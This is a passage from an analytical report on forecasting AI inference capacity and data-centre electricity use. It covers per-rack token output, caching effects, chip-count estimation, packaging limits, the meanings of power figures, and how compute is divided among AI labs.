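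The calibration is a bigger worry. Before the corrections, the theory overestimated the benchmark results 5-fold on average. The gap was smaller in the fastest runs, but even the largest of those used far fewer chips than a full 72-chip rack, so the estimate for a rack is extrapolated from smaller systems.

Epoch AI's choices of speed per user and model also have a large effect. If users expect 100 tokens a second instead of 35, the same rack serves only about 1,200 of them on 8,000-token requests, and its output falls by more than two-thirds, to 122,000 tokens a second. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models. If K3 also had 2.8 times as many active parameters as K2.6, and nothing else changed, switching to it would halve the rack's output.

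### Why long contexts cut capacity so sharply

When the input grows 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rack's output falls 47-fold. Most of the difference comes from attention during prefill. The model has 16 times as many tokens to process and compares each one with 16 times as many earlier tokens, so attention takes 256 times as long, or 45.5 milliseconds per user instead of 0.18. That is three-quarters of the computing time for the request. The time spent applying the parameters rises only 16-fold, from 0.71 to 11.4 milliseconds.

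This estimate is pessimistic for agents, however, because Epoch AI simplifies by treating each request as a single turn, so the rack has to process all 128,000 tokens from scratch. Agents read most of their input from the cache, over 95% of it in Quilici and colleagues' recorded coding sessions. If 95% of the input is cached, prefill covers only 6,400 new tokens, and the computing time per user falls from 59.8 to 7.9 milliseconds. The time taken to read the caches then limits the rack to about 790 users and 28,000 tokens a second. All the racks together produce 1.3 billion tokens a second, 2.5 times Epoch AI's figure for long contexts.

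Caching thus shifts the limit on long requests from computing speed to memory bandwidth. A GB300 rack, which does 50% more arithmetic than a GB200 rack but has the same memory bandwidth, produces 50% more tokens without caching and no more with it. Epoch AI describes long-context work as more memory-bound than short requests, which is true of agents with a working cache but not of the single-turn requests in its own calculation.

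The cache takes up memory capacity as well as bandwidth, because it has to be stored between calls. Quilici and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 and B300 servers. The B300 server has 50% more memory but kept nearly twice as many tokens in fast memory, about 43 million against 22 million, because the model's parameters take up the same space on both. With 384 agents running at once, 91% of the input was already in the B300's fast memory. With 196 agents on the B200, the share was 73%, and the server had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

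Real agent requests also have more input tokens per output token than any in Epoch AI's model. The median in Quilici and colleagues' DeepSeek runs was 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens. But the penalty for long contexts may be smaller in future models. Qwen3.5, for instance, replaces ordinary attention in some layers with a method whose storage doesn't grow with the context. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agent work varies widely in how much memory bandwidth it needs per unit of computing, and predicts more specialised chips as a result.

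### Energy per token as a check

Dividing a rack's power by its token output gives the energy per token, which a forecaster can compare with the per-query estimates. Two rough estimates of a 72-chip rack's power are close. Quilici and colleagues run their benchmark on just over 1,000 chips using about 2 megawatts. That is a little under 2 kilowatts per chip, or about 140 kilowatts per rack. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts each. A GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a rack would need about 120 kilowatts.

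Using 140 kilowatts:

| Request, with 1,000 output tokens | Joules per output token | Wh per request |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 input tokens | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 25,000 input tokens | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 128,000 input tokens, none cached | 15.6 | 4.3 |
| 128,000 input tokens, 95% cached | 5.1 | 1.4 |

The agent figures fit the earlier estimates well. Luo and colleagues' coding task used about 51,000 output tokens. At 5.1 joules per token, that is 72 watt-hours, within the range of 20 to 300 watt-hours that seemed defensible for a commercial service.

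The figure for the shortest request looks too low. It is less than a third of the usual 0.3 watt-hours for a chat answer, although the request covers far more text. Part of the gap is real, because Kimi uses about a third as many parameters per token as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o and runs on newer chips. But Luo and colleagues measured 0.92 joules per token on a busy two-chip server with a model of similar active size, nearly three times the rack's 0.33, and their requests were shorter. The most likely explanation is that the capacity model assumes every rack serves 12,000 simultaneous users all day, which no real service does. Its estimate of 20 billion tokens a second is best treated as an upper limit, and it falls further once training and idle hours are subtracted.

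### How analysts count the chips

All of this rests on the number of racks, which Nvidia doesn't publish by model. Epoch AI works it out from the company's accounts:

1. Take the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division and keep the "compute" part, which has been 80–85% of it in recent years. The rest is networking equipment.
2. Remove the 1–4% that comes from software and cloud services.
3. Split what remains between chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter.
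4. Divide by an average price for each model, pieced together from news reports and analysts' estimates.

For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, for the quarter ending in January 2025. At $33,000 to $42,000 a chip, that would be 260,000 to 330,000 chips if all the revenue came from chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given two sales totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's method. By October 2025, excluding China, the company had sold 4 million chips of the previous generation, Hopper, and 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8% too high and 15% too low. Huang actually gave the Blackwell total as 6 million, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, and a forecaster who misses this will double the supply. The Blackwell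 estimate may be low because the method assumes prices that are slightly too high, or because customers bought more of the cheaper models than it assumes. A 15% error in the number of chips is small compared with the 40-fold effect of context length.

Estimates for companies other than Nvidia are less precise. Google designs its TPU chips with Broadcom, which handles their production. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's AI revenue to estimate how much Google paid, then divides that by an estimated price per chip, based on manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100 and H200 chips, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. Its estimate for Google's TPU v5e is 301,000, with a range of 184,000 to 443,000. The estimates for Amazon rely mainly on one disclosure by the company, and those for Huawei on outside analysts.

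Chip counts can also miss changes in the computing power of each chip. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that shipments rose about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but that their total computing power doubled because Google was moving to more powerful TPUs. The average chip went from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents.

When Epoch AI estimated the memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips, it warned that some chips take time to install, some may never go into service, and old ones wear out. Its capacity model still counts every Blackwell sold by the end of 2025 as working.

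### Memory and packaging as limits on production

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the parameters and caches. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly, and the dominant method is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies. Doubling their share of logic dies would still have left about three-quarters for phones, laptops and everything else. Packaging and memory had no comparable slack, so Epoch AI thinks they limited production.

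The evidence that factories were running near capacity is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compares the designers' use of CoWoS with what the factories could produce, so a share above 90% means the factories were nearly full. For HBM, it compares their use with the value of the whole market, as estimated by the memory maker Micron. AI chips are by far the main use of HBM, so their share would be high even if HBM factories had capacity to spare.

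Both parts still grew quickly. TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Its average capacity over the year roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. The HBM market also roughly doubled in value, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold, so computing power per packaged wafer must have grown about 1.3-fold. For a forecast, multiplying growth in packaging capacity by growth in computing power per wafer gives a ceiling on growth in new computing power, as long as packaging remains the limit.

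Packaging output can also help predict chip shipments. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package the chip about 8 weeks before, so a change in CoWoS output should affect shipments about two months later.

Some chips don't use HBM at all. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chips, which have their memory built in and can move 150 terabytes of data a second, compared with 8 for a GB200 chip. Such chips are a small part of supply so far, but a forecaster who tracks only HBM bandwidth would miss them if they became common.

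### Which growth rate to use

Epoch AI has published at least eight growth rates for the supply of AI computing, ranging from 2.5 to 4.6 times a year. They differ because some describe the stock (all the chips that companies have) and others the flow (the chips they buy in a given period). They also cover different years and measure different properties of the chip.

| Growth per year | What grew | Period |
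|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | Computing power, trend fitted to quarterly sales | since 2022 |
| 3.4× | Computing capacity, in the May 2026 model | past trend, projected forward |
| 4.1× | Memory bandwidth, in the same model | past trend, projected forward |
| 3× | Computing power of all chips (stock) | 2025 |
| 2.7× | Newly installed computing power (flow) | 2025 over 2024 |
| 2.5× | Computing power sold each quarter (flow) | since 2024 |
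| 2.6× | Computing power of all chips (stock) | year to mid-2026 |
| 4.6× | Capacity for agent work (stock) | year to mid-2026 |

Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total available capacity, but Emberson says in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the trend is fitted to the amount sold each quarter. The trend also includes 2023, when sales grew about 6-fold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, whereas sales since 2024 have grown 2.5-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention signs of a further slowdown in *The Epoch Brief*, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips.

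A slowdown in sales growth takes time to show up in the total stock of chips. Suppose the world's chips had 1 unit of computing power at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so companies added 2 units. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, they add 5 units in 2026, and the stock grows 2.7-fold to 8. The year after, they add 12.5 units and the stock grows 2.6-fold. The 2.5-fold and 2.6-fold rates therefore describe the same trend, the first in sales and the second in the stock. The 3.4-fold rate in the May model now looks too high for computing power. Over three years it would multiply capacity by 39, compared with 16 at 2.5-fold.

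The gap between 2.6 and 4.6 instead arises because H100-equivalents leave out memory bandwidth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with the chip sales estimates to get the rate for agents. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year earlier.

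That gain may not repeat every year. The GB300 shows how unevenly it can come, with half as much arithmetic again as the GB200 and no more memory bandwidth. Prices show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power that a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, but it hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as customers switched to Blackwell. (Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year, which is a useful check on any projection of chip sales.)

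A forecast should use the growth rate that matches the kind of work being forecast. The recalculated output for long agent requests with caching was 1.3 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. A year later, the same kinds of chips would produce 3.3 billion at 2.5-fold growth, or 6.1 billion at 4.6-fold. The 4.6-fold rate is the better guide for 2026 because it measures agent work directly and half of it covers that year. For later years, a forecaster should lower the rate towards 2.5-fold unless the next generation of chips again adds memory bandwidth much faster than arithmetic speed.

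## Reading data-centre power figures

Companies and grid operators publish power figures far more readily than chip or token counts, so power is often the best check on a supply estimate. But the figure in "a 1.2-gigawatt data centre" can be the announced capacity, the leased capacity, the substation's capacity, or the power the computers typically draw. These can differ by a factor of two or more at a single site.

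### Six meanings of a gigawatt

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows the difference. OpenAI uses the site, which Crusoe built, and Oracle owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), the last two of the campus's eight buildings probably opened at the start of November 2026.

| Kind of power | What it measures | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | what a company says it will build | 1.2 GW (2.1 GW until OpenAI dropped an expansion) |
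| Contracted | what a customer has signed up to use | 824 MW, counted as IT power |
| Connected | the most the site's grid connection can carry | about 1.2 GW, judging by its two substations |
| IT | what the computers can draw | 824 MW (8 × 103) |
| Peak | what the whole site can draw, with cooling at full load | 1,176 MW (8 × 147) |
| Average | what the whole site draws over a year | roughly 700–940 MW |

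The peak figure uses 147 megawatts per building, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives as its estimate after comparing six sources with figures from 139 to 190. Dividing 147 by the 103 megawatts of IT power gives a peak PUE of 1.43. Peak PUE is higher than the usual yearly PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The average row applies the rule of thumb on Epoch AI's data page that large AI sites use 60–80% of their capacity.

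People often compare IT power with facility power as if they were the same measure. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered 618 megawatts at Abilene, which was three-quarters of the site. Dividing 618 megawatts by the announced 1.2 gigawatts gives only about half, because the first figure is IT power and the second is peak facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that the two measures have not been reported consistently across the project's sites. For instance, the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is 1.4 gigawatts by its developer's count of IT power and about 2 gigawatts by Epoch AI's estimate of facility power.

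Adding up connected power can also count the same load twice. Abilene has a 200-megawatt substation, a 1-gigawatt substation and an on-site gas plant. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, suggests that most or all of the roughly 1.2 gigawatts of turbines Crusoe ordered could be meant for the site. Adding all the turbines to the substations gives 2.4 gigawatts of supply for a campus with a peak load of 1.2 gigawatts.

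A finished building may not be running yet. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four Abilene buildings were operating, with a total of 0.6 gigawatts. A few days later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts of IT power were in use, which is two buildings, and Epoch AI now estimates that the other two started running in late May. The gap between reported and running capacity is wider for company totals. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company has already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, but "securing" means contracts and plans, and Abilene was then the only Stargate site running.

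### Counting machines

A stock model starts from the servers that manufacturers ship. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published the newest one for the United States in June, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The model has four steps:

1. *machines installed = last year's machines + shipments − retirements*, where a machine retires after a fixed life (five years for AI servers).
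2. *average power = share of time busy × busy power + share of time idle × idle power*
3. *IT electricity = machines × average power × 8,760 hours*, added up over every type of equipment.
4. *total electricity = IT electricity × PUE*

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 649 in 2030, or 11.8%. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) They then change one assumption at a time:

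| Change to the central case | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 |
| 15% more custom chips, such as Google's TPUs | 664 |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| Inference servers busy 30% of the time instead of 20%, and idling at 30% of rated power instead of 20% | 782 |
| Everything low | 521 |
| Everything high | 843 |

The assumption about how heavily inference servers are used matters most and has the least data behind it. The laboratory assumed 40% in its 2024 edition. Smith and colleagues cut that to 20% by 2030 after industry experts told them that operators size their fleets for the busiest hour and leave them partly idle the rest of the day. They say nobody has supplied figures to confirm it.

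This assumption conflicts with Epoch AI's. For 2030, Smith and colleagues assign 20% of AI server power to training, at 80% utilisation, and 80% to inference, at 20% utilisation, so the average server is busy 32% of the time. If a busy server draws 80% of its rated power and an idle one 20%, the average draw is 39% of the rating, while Epoch AI expects 60–80% of capacity. AI servers use 55% of the 649 terawatt-hours, or 357. At 70% of rated power they would use about 640, which would push the total past 900, above the published range. Both figures could be right for what they cover, since Epoch AI tracks the largest and newest sites, while the stock model also includes AI servers in companies' own server rooms. The higher rate suits a forecast for a giant campus, and a forecast for a country is better run with both.

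The shipment data also have problems. Market analysts estimate chip numbers from revenue and guessed prices, much as Epoch AI does. The data also count every custom chip as located in the United States, though Google runs some of its TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

Smith and colleagues also convert energy into connected power. Using 649 terawatt-hours over a year of 8,760 hours means drawing an average of 74 gigawatts. They estimate that data centres use only about half of their connected power, because operators build in spare capacity, so the total connected power is 148 gigawatts. If inference servers run at higher load, consumption rises by a fifth but connected power doesn't change. Converting a forecast from gigawatts to terawatt-hours therefore requires a utilisation rate, which most headlines leave out.

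### World totals and scenarios

The IEA's world figures come from a similar model, built on server shipments. In its 2026 edition, the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and its central projection for 2030 is 950. That is close to the 945 projected in *Energy demand from AI*, published the year before. Three other cases vary the uptake of AI, efficiency and supply bottlenecks. In the 2025 edition, consumption doubled by 2030 in the central case and tripled in the highest case, called Lift-Off. The IEA now thinks such fast growth is less likely before 2030 because of bottlenecks, and more likely afterwards.

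Smith and colleagues' projection for the United States doesn't fit well with the IEA's projection for the world. Their growth rates put American use at about 234 terawatt-hours in 2025, just under half of the IEA's world total. Their 2030 figure of 649 terawatt-hours would be 68% of the IEA's total for that year. Use in the rest of the world, including China, would then grow from about 250 to 300 terawatt-hours in five years. The IEA's 2025 edition projected about 430 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different forecasts of server shipments, since the methods are broadly the same. So a forecaster who subtracts their American figure from the IEA's world figure will get a wrong answer for the rest of the world.

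### What utilities and grid operators expect

Utilities instead forecast by adding up what customers say they will need. These forecasts determine which power stations and lines get built. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, publishes scenarios in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), and its range for 2030 is 60% higher than in the previous edition. Smith and colleagues put the new range at roughly 390 to 800 terawatt-hours.

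NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, collects forecasts from across the electricity industry. When Smith and colleagues subtract their own data-centre figures from NERC's total, the rest of the country's demand grows by 24% between 2024 and 2030. That is a lot of growth for factories, heating and cars to account for in six years, so utilities may have included more data centres in their forecasts than the stock model does.

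A connection queue is the list of customers who have asked a grid operator for power. In Texas, large customers were waiting for 63 gigawatts from the operator ERCOT in December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue grew to 130 gigawatts four months later and over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

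These totals overstate demand mainly because developers file requests for the same project with several utilities. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. A developer who wants one gigawatt and can't tell which utility will be quickest has good reason to ask four of them and keep the first good offer. Those requests add four gigawatts to the queues. Each utility sees only its own request, so none can spot the duplicates. Oversized requests inflate the queues further.

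Planned capacity also moves between sites. When OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, it moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took on 900 megawatts next door. A list that included the old plan as well as the two new ones would overstate the total by 900 megawatts.

Comparing a queue with recent growth and chip supply helps put its size in perspective. S&P Global (2026) expects data centres in Texas to draw 13.5 gigawatts from the grid in 2026, up 35.9%, or about 3.6 gigawatts, in a year. If data centres also made up three-quarters of the January queue, they accounted for about 170 gigawatts, or nearly fifty years of growth at that pace. Abilene's buildings each hold 50,000 chips and peak at 147 megawatts, or 2.9 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, using all 170 gigawatts would take almost 60 million chips, while the shipment forecasts that Smith and colleagues use have 19 million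 AI chips going to the whole country in 2030.

Counting only projects that have broken ground removes most of the duplicates, because developers don't start construction at several sites for the same data centre. This count misses projects that start later, so it works only for forecasts of the next two or three years.

### Watching sites from above

Epoch AI counts buildings. At the end of November 2026, its tracking covered 99 AI data centres, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, at 946 megawatts.

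The method depends on the fact that a data centre has to get rid of its heat, usually through equipment that a satellite can see. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

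The overhead accounts for heat from things other than computers, such as power supplies and lights. Epoch AI assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others when it has no better evidence. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

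The cooling model can also go badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for one building. The model can't handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no fans visible from above. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put Colossus 2 between 890 and 1,740 megawatts.

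Incomplete coverage is the bigger problem when estimating a world total. Epoch AI estimates that its sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. Scaling up their 20.4 gigawatts gives about 44 gigawatts of facility power, with a range of 26 to 68. At 70% average use, 44 gigawatts is 270 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will more than triple to about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies about 150 in 2025 and perhaps 230 in 2026 if last year's 50% growth repeated. The two estimates agree fairly well, given that the methods share almost no inputs.

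However, the tracked total is a poor guide to growth. Epoch AI covered 13 sites in November 2025, 86 in September 2026 and 99 in November 2026. Much of the increase therefore comes from Epoch AI finding data centres that already existed. Following the same sites over time avoids this problem.

### From gigawatts to chips and back

OpenAI is the best case for a worked conversion because it has disclosed its power. In Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reads these as year-end figures and converts the last one like this:

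1. Decide what kind of power it is. Friar doesn't say. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to IT power, the usual meaning in the technology industry.
2. Find the power per chip, including its share of everything else in the computer halls. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip and a GB200 rack 1,833. Networking and other equipment add 14%, which makes 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
3. Estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI rents on long contracts, so its fleet should resemble what Nvidia sold while it was growing, or about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each newer Blackwell. A group of 2.48 such chips draws 4,240 watts. A Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the group counts as 4.01, and a megawatt holds about 945.
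4. Multiply. 1,900 megawatts × 945 is 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate is a little lower because the model includes some older A100 chips and allows for a 10% chance that the figure is facility power. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing ($16.3 billion in 2025) by rental prices and got 1.64 million.

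The number of H100-equivalents that a given amount of power can run depends heavily on the mix of chips. With only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and with only GB200s it would be 2.3 million. A common mistake is to divide by the 700 watts on an H100's data sheet, which gives 2.7 million because it excludes the power used by the rest of the server and the room. The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt also changes over time. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 is 384,000 H100-equivalents on 0.6 gigawatts, or 640 per megawatt, compared with 916 a year later. The 0.2 gigawatts of 2023 could have run at most about 138,000, and only if every chip had been an H100.

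To get yearly electricity, use the average PUE and a utilisation rate:

*TWh per year = IT gigawatts × PUE × utilisation × 8.76*

Smith and colleagues put the average PUE of American AI sites at 1.145 in 2024. At that PUE, a site with 1.9 gigawatts of IT equipment would use 11.4 terawatt-hours a year at 60% utilisation and 15.2 at 80%. It would use 7.4 at 39%, the utilisation that their assumptions imply for the average AI server.

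Those are the figures for a full year at the capacity of December 2025. OpenAI started that year with 0.6 gigawatts, and with steady exponential growth its average over the year was about 1.13. Its actual use in 2025 was therefore more like 6.8 to 9.1 terawatt-hours, or 1.4–1.9% of the world's data-centre total. Using the year-end capacity overstates a year's electricity by two-thirds when capacity is tripling. (The total covers training and research as well as serving users.)

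### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the actual figure. Researchers at Berkeley Lab counted the equipment, measured its power use, and found that all the country's office and network machines used about 2% of its electricity. The forecast was too high by more than a factor of ten. Around 2017, data centres used 60 to 80 terawatt-hours, also about 2%.

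Data centres' electricity consumption hardly grew in the early 2010s, even though internet use did, because companies moved work from their own half-idle servers to large cloud sites with better cooling and fuller servers. *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports* recounts that in 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that consumption would stay flat. That forecast was reasonable for a year or two, but then the easy efficiency gains ran out and AI servers arrived. In December 2024 Berkeley Lab reported that load had tripled in a decade and could double or triple again by 2028.

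Some forecasts since then have been too high and others too low. An IEA chart from January 2024, described in techyes' *Data center ai crypto bitcoin mining electricity report iea*, projected that demand would pass 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026. The projection seems to include cryptocurrency mining, but data centres without mining used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so it was almost certainly far too high. EPRI now thinks its own earlier range was too low.

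Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition forecast that data centres would use 6.7–12% of American electricity by 2028. RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab* reported the top of that range as 580 terawatt-hours. The new edition's central estimate for 2028 is 464 terawatt-hours, in the middle of the old range. The estimate for 2023 also fell, after analysts lowered their count of the chips that Nvidia and its rivals had shipped. It was 176 terawatt-hours, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) still quotes, but the growth rates in the new edition imply about 168.

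Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Abilene, due in July, reached one gigawatt around November. In late November, Meta's Prometheus, due in May, had 676 megawatts of IT power, and Microsoft's Fayetteville site near Atlanta, due in March, had 636. Even at a peak PUE of 1.4, both were still below one gigawatt of facility power. Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle site passed one gigawatt during the year. At least three of the five sites were therefore late, even though those three were already under construction when Epoch AI made the forecast.

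Most of the large misses happened because the forecaster measured one factor carefully and assumed that another would continue as before. Huber and Mills extended the growth of the internet and ignored how little power a PC drew. The 2016 projection extended past efficiency savings and didn't include any new kind of server. The same error could arise with AI chips. Forecasts of how many will ship in 2030 have fallen by as much as half since the 2024 edition, while revenue forecasts have risen, because each chip has become larger and more expensive. A model that multiplied the old number of chips by the new power per chip would have been too high by up to a factor of two. Smith and colleagues avoid this by counting future chips in units of one current model, Nvidia's B300, with its power held fixed, so a bigger chip counts as more units.

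## Separating inference from training and research

Only some of the chips behind a sales or power estimate serve users, so a forecaster has to make several reductions:

*chips serving users of language models = chips sold × share installed × share running language models × share serving users*

To estimate how many chips run inference, forecasters start with the total and subtract chips still waiting for installation, then those that rank advertisements and videos, then those that train new models or run experiments. Nobody publishes these shares for the whole world, so forecasters have to estimate them from a handful of companies.

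### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks which companies own AI chips, but most leading developers rent theirs. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates who uses the chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to go into service, or 12 million if they take two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, or 20–30% of the operating total. The AI labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%, so the five developers with the most computing power probably had under half.

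You's evidence differs for each company. For OpenAI, he used the company's disclosed power capacity. For Anthropic, he relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For xAI, he started from the company's two large sites in Memphis.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published fuller estimates with 90% ranges. The last column divides the central figures by the 16 million chips in operation.

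| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
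| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

With a two-quarter delay, the five developers' share rises to about 47%. It doesn't rise further because the longer delay also reduces the estimates for Google and Meta, as these are based on chip purchases. The share is therefore under half in both cases, but only narrowly in the second. The other chips run smaller developers' language models, open models, image and video generators, scientific models and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

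### Where the estimate is weakest

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, and its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. That half covers both chips rented to outsiders, such as Anthropic, and Gemini models sold to businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which averages to 46% of Google's operating chips, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. Google hasn't explained whether "half" refers to power, money or computing speed. The finance chief's figure also conflicts with a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's capacity, since that would leave little room for other internal uses.

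Meta's chips also run the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram, which are themselves large AI models. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that these systems took 50–60% of Meta's AI chips. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips Meta added that year to its AI lab. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80% for the lab's share, which it acknowledges is rough.

Models hosted by cloud companies cause a different problem because they are counted differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computers that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, so Epoch AI leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise the total by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the computers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models, so its total already includes that compute, at roughly 10%. Deployment forecasts should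 include both, since a customer who uses GPT through Microsoft is as much a user as one who goes to OpenAI directly.

The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, and so could an error in the memo.

Companies also rent chips to one another. In May 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 site, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The $1.25 billion monthly payment also covers some of Colossus 2. A forecaster who adds the compute Anthropic uses to the compute SpaceX owns counts the rented chips twice.

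The labs' shares can't rise indefinitely, either. In You's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, the labs can grow only as fast as chip production, so extending their recent growth for more than a few years would give them more computing power than exists.

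### How labs divide their computing

The most detailed evidence is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from investor documents, seen by journalists, that listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024. On that assumption, training and research cost $5 billion and inference cost $1.8 billion, or 26% of the total.

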